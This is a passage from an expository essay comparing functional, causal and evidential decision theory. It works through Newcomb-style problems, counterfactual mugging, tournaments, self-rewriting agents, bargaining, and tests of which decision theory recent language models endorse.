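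Comparing how much money agents end up with gives FDT's supporters an unwelcome result in the smoking lesion problem. Smokers end up far poorer on average than people who refrain, yet Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent should smoke. They would have to explain that the smokers' choices didn't make them poorer, which is the same thing causal decision theorists say about two-boxers' choices.

A more careful comparison would assign people theories at random, before any predictor examined them. The lesion would then be equally common in every group. People assigned EDT would give up smoking, which is worth $1,000 to them, and be no healthier for it. In Newcomb's problem, people assigned a one-boxing theory would still get rich, because the predictor would examine them after the assignment. This experiment would favour FDT's choice in both problems.

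But it measures the effects of *having* a theory, so a causal decision theorist would predict the same results and deny that they bear on what to do once the predictor has gone.

### The person who sees tails

Keith Wynroe reaches a similar conclusion in *You're Not One "You"* by splitting the agent into several people. He starts from a small version of counterfactual mugging, in which the agent gets $2 on heads if the predictor expects she would pay $1 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $0.50 on average.

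Wynroe then splits the roles among three people. Alice accepts the gamble, Bob collects any winnings on heads, and Clare decides whether to pay on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who care only about themselves. So Alice wants Clare to pay, and the arrangement suits Bob. The coin lands tails and Clare keeps her dollar. She isn't being stupid, because any winnings would have gone to Bob.

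Wynroe suggests that in the original case, the agent before the toss is like Alice and the agent who sees tails is like Clare. The earlier agent cares about what happens to her under both results of the toss, while the later agent may care only about the futures still open to her. If the later agent refuses, the two have failed to coordinate, as people with different aims often do. The earlier agent's wish to bind the later one is then an ordinary way of dealing with someone who has different aims.

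This makes the argument from results circular. Agents who pay do better by the standard of the person before the toss, but the dispute is over whether the person who sees tails should adopt that standard. Wynroe thinks it would be just as circular for a supporter of EDT to boast that her theory maximises expected value given all the agent's evidence. He directs the charge at FDT because its supporters are the ones who keep appealing to performance.

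His three people leave out a difference that many find important. Clare never agreed to the gamble, while the woman who sees tails accepted it a moment ago and could have been the one to collect. Someone might well think this gives her a reason to pay, but that argument is about promises or being the same person over time, and doesn't depend on who ends up richer.

A comment below the post describes the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, in which the agent's selves before and after the toss have less to disagree about. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $1, and he gives the agent $2 if she would have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays ends up $1 ahead either way, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. So an agent who sees tails agrees with her earlier self that it is better to be a payer than a refuser. She could still reason that the $2 depends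 on what she would have done on heads, so refusing now saves her $1. Whether she should pay is therefore still in dispute, even though payers do better by everyone's standard.

### Algorithms, bodies and genes

Another objection is that FDT and CDT aren't rivals because they disagree about what an agent is. On Garrabrant's grid, an FDT agent identifies with her algorithm and a CDT agent with her body. So the twin prisoner's dilemma has one agent in two rooms according to FDT, and two agents according to CDT. A critic on LessWrong concluded that the theories address different problems, so comparing their winnings doesn't show which gives better advice. His analogy was two utilitarians who both want to maximise pleasure but disagree about which creatures are conscious. They will recommend different acts, though their disagreement isn't about ethics.

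*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which sets out the commitment theory described earlier, includes a similar complaint that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". It also quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the academics' lack of interest to a different understanding of the project of decision theory.

The critic on LessWrong illustrated his point with a parody called *genetic decision theory* (GDT). Its followers reason causally but believe that an agent is her genes. A GDT agent who plays the prisoner's dilemma against her identical twin thinks that she is choosing for both of them. She expects $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects, so she cooperates. Her twin also follows GDT and does the same, so each gets $1,000,000, while twins who follow CDT get $1,000 each. GDT beats CDT as impressively as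 FDT does, though nobody has given any reason to think that people are their genes.

One reply is that such pictures can be checked against the facts. Identical twins often make different choices, and a GDT agent who ignores this can lose money. If her twin follows CDT, she cooperates and gets nothing, while the twin gets $1,001,000. An FDT agent who expects an exact copy of herself to choose as she does is right, because two runs of one program on the same input give the same output. On this view, the genetic picture is false, and someone who thinks the predictor has no copy of her may be wrong in the same way.

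The reply works against GDT but does little to support FDT. The critic agreed that some pictures of the agent are more accurate than others, but said that people should compare the pictures directly instead of comparing winnings. A CDT agent can also know that the predictor has an exact copy of her, correctly forecast what it will do, and still deny that she controls it. Watching them both make the same choice a thousand times wouldn't refute her, because she expected them to.

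### A tournament of decision theories

An obvious way to compare the theories in practice is to run a competition between agents that follow them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Someone could similarly fill a simulated world with predictors, police interrogators and drivers who rescue stranded travellers, then see which theory's followers end up richest. Topper (2020) has done something like this, putting FDT in an evolutionary environment where it competes against other theories, and argues that FDT's potential for superiority is robust.

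The result of any such tournament depends on how often each problem comes up. Suppose the contestants face only counterfactual muggings and requests like Alice's. With the original stakes, an FDT agent averages $4,950 more than a CDT agent in each mugging but ends up $9 worse off each time someone like Alice asks for money back. FDT wins if there are fewer than 550 such requests for every mugging, and CDT wins if there are more.

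*How can we compare decision theories?*, an earlier LessWrong post, discusses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the same difficulty arises. The best strategy against someone who always defects is to defect every time, but cooperating usually works better against someone who copies one's last move. No strategy is best against every opponent, so which one does best overall depends on the opponents it faces.

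The organisers could try to use the frequencies with which agents will really meet each problem, but nobody knows what those are, and estimates of them will change as people learn more. Entering a program that identifies each problem and switches to whichever theory wins it wouldn't help either. That program might beat every other entrant, but its author would need to know in advance which theory wins each problem, and a decision theory is supposed to help agents who don't know that.

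A tournament's results also depend on what the contestants want. In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose Twinky follows CDT but cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, their combined sentence is two years if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, it is ten years either way. So Twinky never does worse by staying silent and may do better. If both reason this way, each serves one year, the same as two FDT agents.

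Pride can similarly protect against blackmail. Someone who would rather ruin himself than let his blackmailer profit will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this has little reason to threaten him. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares about others. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

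A reader objected that this confuses an agent's goals with her strategy and gives up any standard for judging decision theories. That may be a good reason to distinguish goals from strategy in theory, but the caring CDT agents and the selfish FDT agents would get the same score in a tournament based on years in prison.

### Comparisons that still work

A tournament is still useful to someone deciding what to build. If she specifies which problems the agent will face, how often it will face them and what she wants from it, she can work out which design does best on average. The answer will apply to that list of problems, and she will have measured success in advance, as a designer should.

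Results can also count against a theory when its rival shares its standpoint and its view of the agent. The first version of UDT and its successor, UDT1.1, both evaluate outcomes from before observation and treat the agent as an algorithm. Dai's two numbered copies get nothing under the first version and $10 each under UDT1.1. A supporter of the first version can't reply that the $10 was never available or that it was measured from the wrong moment, so her theory did worse by her own standard.

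Even when two theories share a picture of what an agent is, comparing their agents' winnings may not show which theory is better. TDT and FDT agents both identify with their algorithms, but only the TDT agent updates on what she observes. Wynroe shows that their average winnings in counterfactual mugging can't settle whether she should.

FDT's apparent advantage over EDT in the smoking lesion problem can also disappear when both theories are applied with the same picture of the agent. An EDT agent who thinks of herself as an algorithm can reason that if she smokes, it will be because she is following her theory. The statistics come from people who smoked because of a lesion, so they give her no reason to expect cancer if she smokes. She therefore smokes, as the FDT agent does.

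People on every side might also agree to reject a theory if it leads them into something they know is worse for them however things turn out. Many standard arguments for principles of rationality work this way, including those about agents who accept a series of bets certain to lose money. But Jesse Clifton and a co-author argue that principles like this give little guidance about what to do. For example, such principles don't settle counterfactual mugging when one judges policies before the toss, because paying does better on heads and refusing does better on tails. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, however, always paying beats always refusing on both results, so someone choosing between those two policies can ignore the coin's odds.

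## How far functional decision theory serves each purpose

Nobody has a neutral measure of which decision theory does better, but we can still ask whether FDT serves a particular purpose better than CDT or EDT. The answer varies a good deal with the purpose.

| Purpose | What FDT adds to CDT | What FDT adds to EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a single act | Different verdicts, but no argument for them that a causal decision theorist has to accept | A reason to ignore correlations like the one in XOR blackmail |
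| Choosing a policy | Nothing if the agent chooses before the prediction, a lot if she chooses afterwards | Very little, if the EDT agent also compares policies |
| Designing an agent | Better results against predictors who examined its predecessor | Perhaps more reliable behaviour in imperfect reasoners |
| Advising people | A reason to be trustworthy when nobody will find out | A narrower view of whose choices go with one's own |
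| Understanding rationality | The idea of the agent as an algorithm, and several new puzzles | Much the same |

### Judging a single act

A CDT agent considering act A asks what might happen if she chose it. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an FDT agent instead asks what would happen if A were the right choice according to FDT.

On that wording, FDT is awkward to use for judging other people. Suppose Bob follows CDT, so the predictor has left box B empty. If FDT had recommended something else, the box would still be empty, because the predictor was working out what Bob would do and Bob doesn't consult FDT. So Bob is right to take both boxes. But under Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, which refers to the agent's own decision function, Bob should have taken only box B, because if his function had returned "one box", the predictor would have put the million there.

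To reach the second verdict, a judge must know which function produces Bob's decision. This is easy if Bob is a program. But if he is a man who has heard arguments on both sides and will act on whichever he heard last, his decision may depend on most of what is in his head, and it is much less clear which function he and the predictor both computed.

Soares has an argument that might persuade a causal decision theorist to accept FDT's verdicts. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is either right or wrong about the agent, and she can consider the two cases separately before combining them. If the predictor is wrong, taking both boxes is better. If he is right, taking one box gets her $1,000,000 and taking both gets her $1,000. Soares says the theories all agree about how to combine cases, so any disagreement must be about an individual case, and it is hard to see how anyone could prefer the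 $1,000.

But a causal decision theorist can refuse to divide the problem this way. CDT requires states that the agent's act can't affect, and the act does affect whether the predictor was right. If box B is full, the agent makes the forecast right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. So the argument works only for people who already reject CDT's way of setting up the problem.

People who want to take one box can also justify it without FDT. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn keeps CDT but gives the agent a more detailed model of her situation, which includes how her beliefs, desires and intentions cause her act. He argues that such an agent takes one box, and that the same method justifies drinking in the toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, someone wins a prize for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, and she has the money before the time comes to drink it.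 Like Barnett, Spohn relies only on ordinary causes. FDT's distinctive verdicts therefore concern cases with no suitable causal link, such as twins whose programmers independently wrote the same algorithm.

### Choosing a policy

An agent who chooses her policy before anyone predicts it doesn't need FDT, because CDT recommends the same policies because of their effects. FDT makes a difference when she chooses after the predictor has made the prediction.

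Some of the benefits people credit to FDT come just from planning ahead. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes an *insurance problem* with no predictor in it. A lesion harms only people who smoke. Not smoking is worth 0, and smoking is worth −1 to someone with the lesion and 1 to someone without it. Suppose 80% of smokers have the lesion and 80% of non-smokers don't. After deciding whether to smoke, the agent can bet that she fits this pattern. She gains 0.5 if she does and loses 1.5 if she doesn't.

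Suppose a CDT agent initially thinks she is 40% likely to have the lesion. Smoking is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so she smokes. After smoking, she thinks she is 80% likely to have it, so the bet is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.1 and she takes it. She ends up with −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 if she has the lesion and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 if she doesn't. Her choices guarantee a loss, when she could have had 0 by neither smoking nor betting.

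An FDT agent who ranks whole policies would never choose this combination. Neither would a CDT agent who chose both steps at the start and kept to them, since she would see that smoking and refusing the bet was worth 0.2. Both agents can avoid the combination without the idea of a shared mathematical function.

FDT's advantage over EDT also shrinks once both theories compare policies. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski says it takes a problem called Troll Bridge to make them really differ. In this problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of faulty reasoning, and an agent that reasons about its own reasoning can decide not to cross even when crossing is safe. According to Demski, EDT fails this problem and versions of FDT often succeed. The problem depends on the agent being an imperfect reasoner, but Garrabrant notes that every real agent is one,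 so he doesn't think researchers can ignore such cases.

### The successor a CDT agent would build

Suppose a program that follows CDT can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. on Monday. It expects to play Newcomb's game many times after that, against predictors who are right 99% of the time. Some predictors will examine the new program, while others examined the old one on Sunday and worked out what it would become.

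If a predictor will examine the new program, CDT favours writing one that takes one box, just as it favours binding oneself the evening before the prediction. If the predictor finished on Sunday, nothing the program does on Monday can change the contents of box B, so a successor that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more. The CDT program therefore writes a successor that takes one box if the predictor examined the program after seven and both boxes if he examined it earlier.

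In Arbital's *Son of CDT*, this successor treats the time when the CDT agent produced its code as "a special moment of magical significance". It acts as if it controls things that are logically correlated with its choice, but only those causally downstream of its creation. Any programs it goes on to write keep that same cutoff date.

The table shows what each agent would win on average.

| | Predictor examined the new program | Predictor examined the old program |
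|---|---|---|
| CDT agent that never rewrites itself | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT agent's successor | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Agent that has followed FDT all along | $990,000 | $990,000 |

A supporter of FDT would tell the CDT program to turn itself into an FDT agent on Monday, since a good predictor would have foreseen that change on Sunday too. The CDT program can accept this, but it treats the forecast as settled, so it calculates that changing would only lose it $1,000.

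The successor may not know when the predictor looked. Let r be the probability that he looked after seven. Taking one box gains the successor $979,000 on average if he looked after seven and loses it $1,000 if he looked before. CDT therefore favours one box if r is more than 1,000 / 980,000, or about 0.1%. With these stakes, the successor would behave like an FDT agent unless the predictor had almost certainly looked before seven.

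A break like the one at seven o'clock has odd results in other cases. One defender of FDT imagines a woman who adopts the successor's way of deciding when she turns 20. She coordinates with her friends in an election because they came to think alike while discussing voting in the summer after her birthday. She ignores any similarity that dates from their shared childhood, even if it is just as strong. The defender thinks this distinction is unprincipled and exists only because she began with CDT. A causal decision theorist can reply that it is principled, because her change at 20 could affect only what came afterwards.

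The successor also needn't have exactly this form. A CDT agent writes whatever program it expects to have the best effects, which depends on the situations it expects the program to face. If it expected someone to pay a fortune to agents that pick options in alphabetical order, it would write an agent that did that.

### How much designers agree

People who write AI systems are usually better placed than the program on Monday morning, because nobody can have examined a system before it exists. A programmer who accepts CDT can therefore build a system that takes one box with every predictor who will study it. She would want an exception only for predictors who had already studied her and worked out what she would build.

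So people who disagree about what makes an act rational may still agree about what to build. In *christiano decision theory excerpt*, a transcript of part of an 80,000 Hours interview, Paul Christiano says he hopes nobody thinks an AI should use causal decision theory. He says even causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend it, because building such an AI has bad consequences. He thinks everyone more or less agrees that an AI should use something closer to the updateless theories.

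He admits that philosophers rarely think about this question, so he is partly predicting what they would say if pressed. A researcher sympathetic to CDT confirmed the prediction for himself and a few others he knew, but noted that the sample was small. He concluded that people working on AI safety don't urgently need to settle which criterion of rationality is correct.

Defenders of FDT reply that the theories would clearly disagree if people could be copied. Suppose someone scans a causal decision theorist in her sleep and runs the copy. In the morning, the two wake in separate rooms and learn that they are in the twin prisoner's dilemma. FDT and EDT tell each of them to cooperate, and CDT tells each to defect. She would have bound herself to cooperate if somebody had warned her the night before, but nobody did. It doesn't help her that designers agree, since nobody designed her for this.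 An AI copied without warning could be in the same position, unless its designers had already made it cooperate with copies of itself.

The agreement is also mostly about what not to build. A designer who has ruled out CDT still has to decide how much her system should update, and whether it should weigh its options by causes, correlations or something else. FDT can't yet settle the second question, because nobody has worked out how a program should identify everything that depends on its own function.

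### Advice for people

Christiano's rule of thumb for ordinary life is that a person making a decision should consider both its direct consequences and what would follow if other people had believed she would decide that way. In his example, passing on something she heard in confidence might do some good, but if people had expected her to do that, they wouldn't have told her.

To put numbers on this, suppose that hearing a friend's secret is worth 20 to her and passing it on is worth another 5. Her friend reads her character correctly 70% of the time and confides only in people who seem discreet. The two policies have these values:

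Keep secrets: 0.7 × 20 = 14

Pass them on: 0.3 × (20 + 5) = 7.5

Keeping secrets is better as long as the friend is right more than about 56% of the time.

Once she knows the secret, CDT recommends passing it on if doing so has no further bad consequences. But it usually does, since people talk and she may lose the friend, so a sensible follower of CDT keeps most secrets too. Christiano's rule makes a difference when nobody would ever find out. He guesses that decision theory accounts for perhaps a third of the variation in practical choices like these, alongside complicated questions of fact. At first he expected the rule not to hold up, but the more he has studied the details, the closer the answers have come to it.

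The rule also requires less than FDT does. The friend judges her by her face and past behaviour, both of which her character helped cause, so MacAskill's global CDT would also recommend that she become discreet. An adviser who used FDT would first have to decide whether the friend's hunch counts as computing the same function she does.

Voting shows more clearly how FDT's advice might differ from EDT's. A reader of *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* suggests a simple model with ten voters and two candidates. One voter knows that all ten have the same chance of supporting the first candidate, and that this chance is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. If she votes for the first candidate, she should think it 60% likely that the chance is 60%, and she expects 9 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 4.68 of the other nine to vote for the first candidate too. If she votes for the second, she expects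 4.32 of them to vote for the first.

An EDT voter who chooses the first candidate over the second counts 0.36 extra votes for that candidate among the other nine voters, while a CDT voter counts none. An FDT voter would count only the part of the correlation that comes from other voters using the same reasoning as she does, and the model doesn't include a figure for that part. Demski suspects it is usually tiny. If theories like these change how she votes, she belongs to a very small group of voters, so she should act much as if she had one vote.

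### Puzzles solved and puzzles exposed

Dai hoped that decision theory would teach people about rationality and help with old puzzles. Demski thinks nearly everyone who has thought hard about the subject accepts that an agent controls the policy of other agents who resemble her closely enough. He must mean people in his own circle, because many causal decision theorists have thought hard about this idea and don't accept it. He regards updating and counterfactuals as still open. If he is right, the idea that FDT was mainly meant to explain is also the most widely accepted in that circle.

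FDT leaves some of Dai's puzzles unsolved. Bensinger once heard someone describe UDT as FDT plus a theory of anthropics, which implies that FDT alone doesn't cover what an observer should infer from her own existence. FDT also makes the need for a theory of logical uncertainty more obvious, because its agents have to imagine their functions returning outputs that those functions can't return.

Later work made the puzzle about updating harder. Suppose the mugger in counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, with even in place of tails and odd in place of heads. An agent who doesn't know the digit should want to be someone who pays, just as she would before a coin toss. But if she first calculates that the digit is even and acts on this, she refuses to pay.

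*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* counts this as a case that MacAskill's global CDT can't handle. Once the agent knows the digit, she also knows that it could never have been odd, so even when she evaluates dispositions, refusing looks better. An agent who leaves the digit out of her reasoning does well against this mugger, but if she left out everything she knows about mathematics, she couldn't work out what any policy is worth.

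An agent who learns everything and then decides which facts to use has already given up the benefit of not knowing, because her decision depends on what she has learned. Many theories lie between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and each lets the agent use some facts and not others. FDT's formula doesn't determine which of them to use, because it starts from a set of probabilities and leaves open how much the agent should know before she forms them.

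The same difficulty appears in bargaining. In the game of Chicken, two players each decide whether to push or hold back. Say that each gets 5 if both hold back. If only one pushes, she gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both push, they fight and each gets −20. A player who waits to see what her opponent does, like Dai's AI that simulates its rival for too long, lets him commit to pushing. She then holds back and gets 2.

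She can avoid that by committing first. Let c be her probability that he will hold back. Pushing is worth 8c − 20(1 − c) and holding back is worth 5c + 2(1 − c), so pushing is better if c is more than 0.88. If both players start out 90% sure that the other will hold back, and both commit before learning more, they fight. Thinking longer might have shown them the danger, but each has a reason not to, since becoming convinced that her opponent will push would make her hold back.

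FDT solves this problem for players who know they are running the same algorithm on the same information. They will make the same choice, so they both hold back and get 5 rather than −20. FDT doesn't solve it for players who reason differently, and two FDT agents with the wrong starting beliefs could fight as readily as anyone else. Some people think that such races come from bad reasoning, because a good reasoner wouldn't treat accurate information about others as dangerous, and that a better updateless theory would avoid them. The reply is that updateless agents act on the beliefs they started with, so two agents with different starting beliefs may still fight even if each follows a policy that is excellent given its own beliefs.

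### What AI systems choose

Dai also wanted to understand how flawed decision procedures might make AI systems fail. Casper argues that even a very capable system could keep such a flaw indefinitely if the flaw did no harm in the situations the system usually met. In one of his examples, a game with two boxes, a reliable predictor puts $3 in the box he expects the agent not to take and charges her $1 for taking the other.

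Suppose she can also decline to play. If she thinks the predictor chose box A with probability p, then by CDT's formula, A is worth 3 − 4p dollars and B is worth 4p − 1. These always add up to $2, so at least one box looks worth $1 or more. So a CDT agent plays and loses a dollar nearly every time. EDT and FDT agents expect to lose a dollar whichever box they take, so they decline. FDT helps identify this weakness in CDT, but EDT does so just as well.

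Nobody programs today's language models to follow one of these theories, but people can check which theory their answers fit. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, jacktlab asked models current in 2025 what they would do in Newcomb's problem, with web search switched off. All of them favoured one box, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* repeats the exercise with seven models from early 2026, among them Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2. They all took one box too, and in the smoking lesion problem they chose to smoke. FDT recommends this combination, but an EDT agent who uses the tickle defence could also choose it.

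Both checks used famous puzzles that were surely in the models' training data. DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions created at Redwood Research, is a broader test. According to Epoch AI, which publishes the results, Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of its 537 questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands problems of this kind. The other 130 ask what it would choose or recommend. DTBench's creators report that models that score higher on the first group also tend to prefer EDT's answers to CDT's.

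That could mean that understanding the problems leads a reasoner away from CDT or, as some readers of the results suspect, that the companies with the best models train them on more text from LessWrong. The benchmark also has few questions on which EDT and FDT disagree, so a model whose answers match EDT may favour FDT.

Some models prefer functional decision theory when asked directly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred it 100 times out of 100. The wording of the question matters, though. Someone else found that Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default, but took only one when the prompt told it to ignore what philosophers think.

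The experiment in the title shows that training can shift these preferences. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, by trial and error in situations resembling the twin prisoner's dilemma. It then became somewhat more favorable to CDT, and 24 of its answers to DTBench's questions about preferences moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT. This may be because defecting scores higher than cooperating in any given game, whatever the twin does, so the training reinforces defecting.

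None of this shows what a model would do when the stakes are real, since a model can recommend FDT in conversation and act differently in a task. But people run many copies of the same model at once, so it matters whether those copies treat their choices as linked. FDT lets researchers ask this question precisely, even though they can't yet build an agent that follows the theory.

### Whether the dispute is about words

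Christiano thinks much of the argument is verbal. He sees real uncertainty, both among philosophers and on LessWrong, about whether to reason causally or evidentially. But on whether to update, he thinks the two camps mostly differ over "the project of decision theory". People who build AI want to know how a machine should make decisions, while philosophers have other questions and use words like "right" differently. He doesn't find this alarming, since two communities that rarely talk to each other can develop different vocabularies.

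One way to test whether the disagreement is only verbal is to ask what somebody should do, without using the words "right" and "rational". Parfit's hitchhiker has got home and is standing at a cash machine. She never committed to paying and has no particular attachment to keeping her word. An adviser who follows CDT tells her to keep the $1,000, and one who follows FDT tells her to hand it over. She can't do both, so the advisers disagree about more than vocabulary.

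Christiano answers that, if they could, most causal decision theorists would stop doing what they call the right thing and become the kind of people they want to be. This narrows the disagreement a good deal. If the hitchhiker expects to meet more drivers who can read her face, both advisers will tell her to become someone who pays. But the driver waiting outside has already rescued her, so by CDT's standard, becoming a payer in time to pay him costs $1,000 and gains nothing.

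Christiano allows that some of the disagreement may be about facts. At the cash machine, he would take seriously the possibility that he existed only in the mind of somebody in the desert who was working out what he would do. Whether an imagined person could have experiences like his is a question about minds, so two people who accept the same decision theory could answer it differently and give the hitchhiker different advice.
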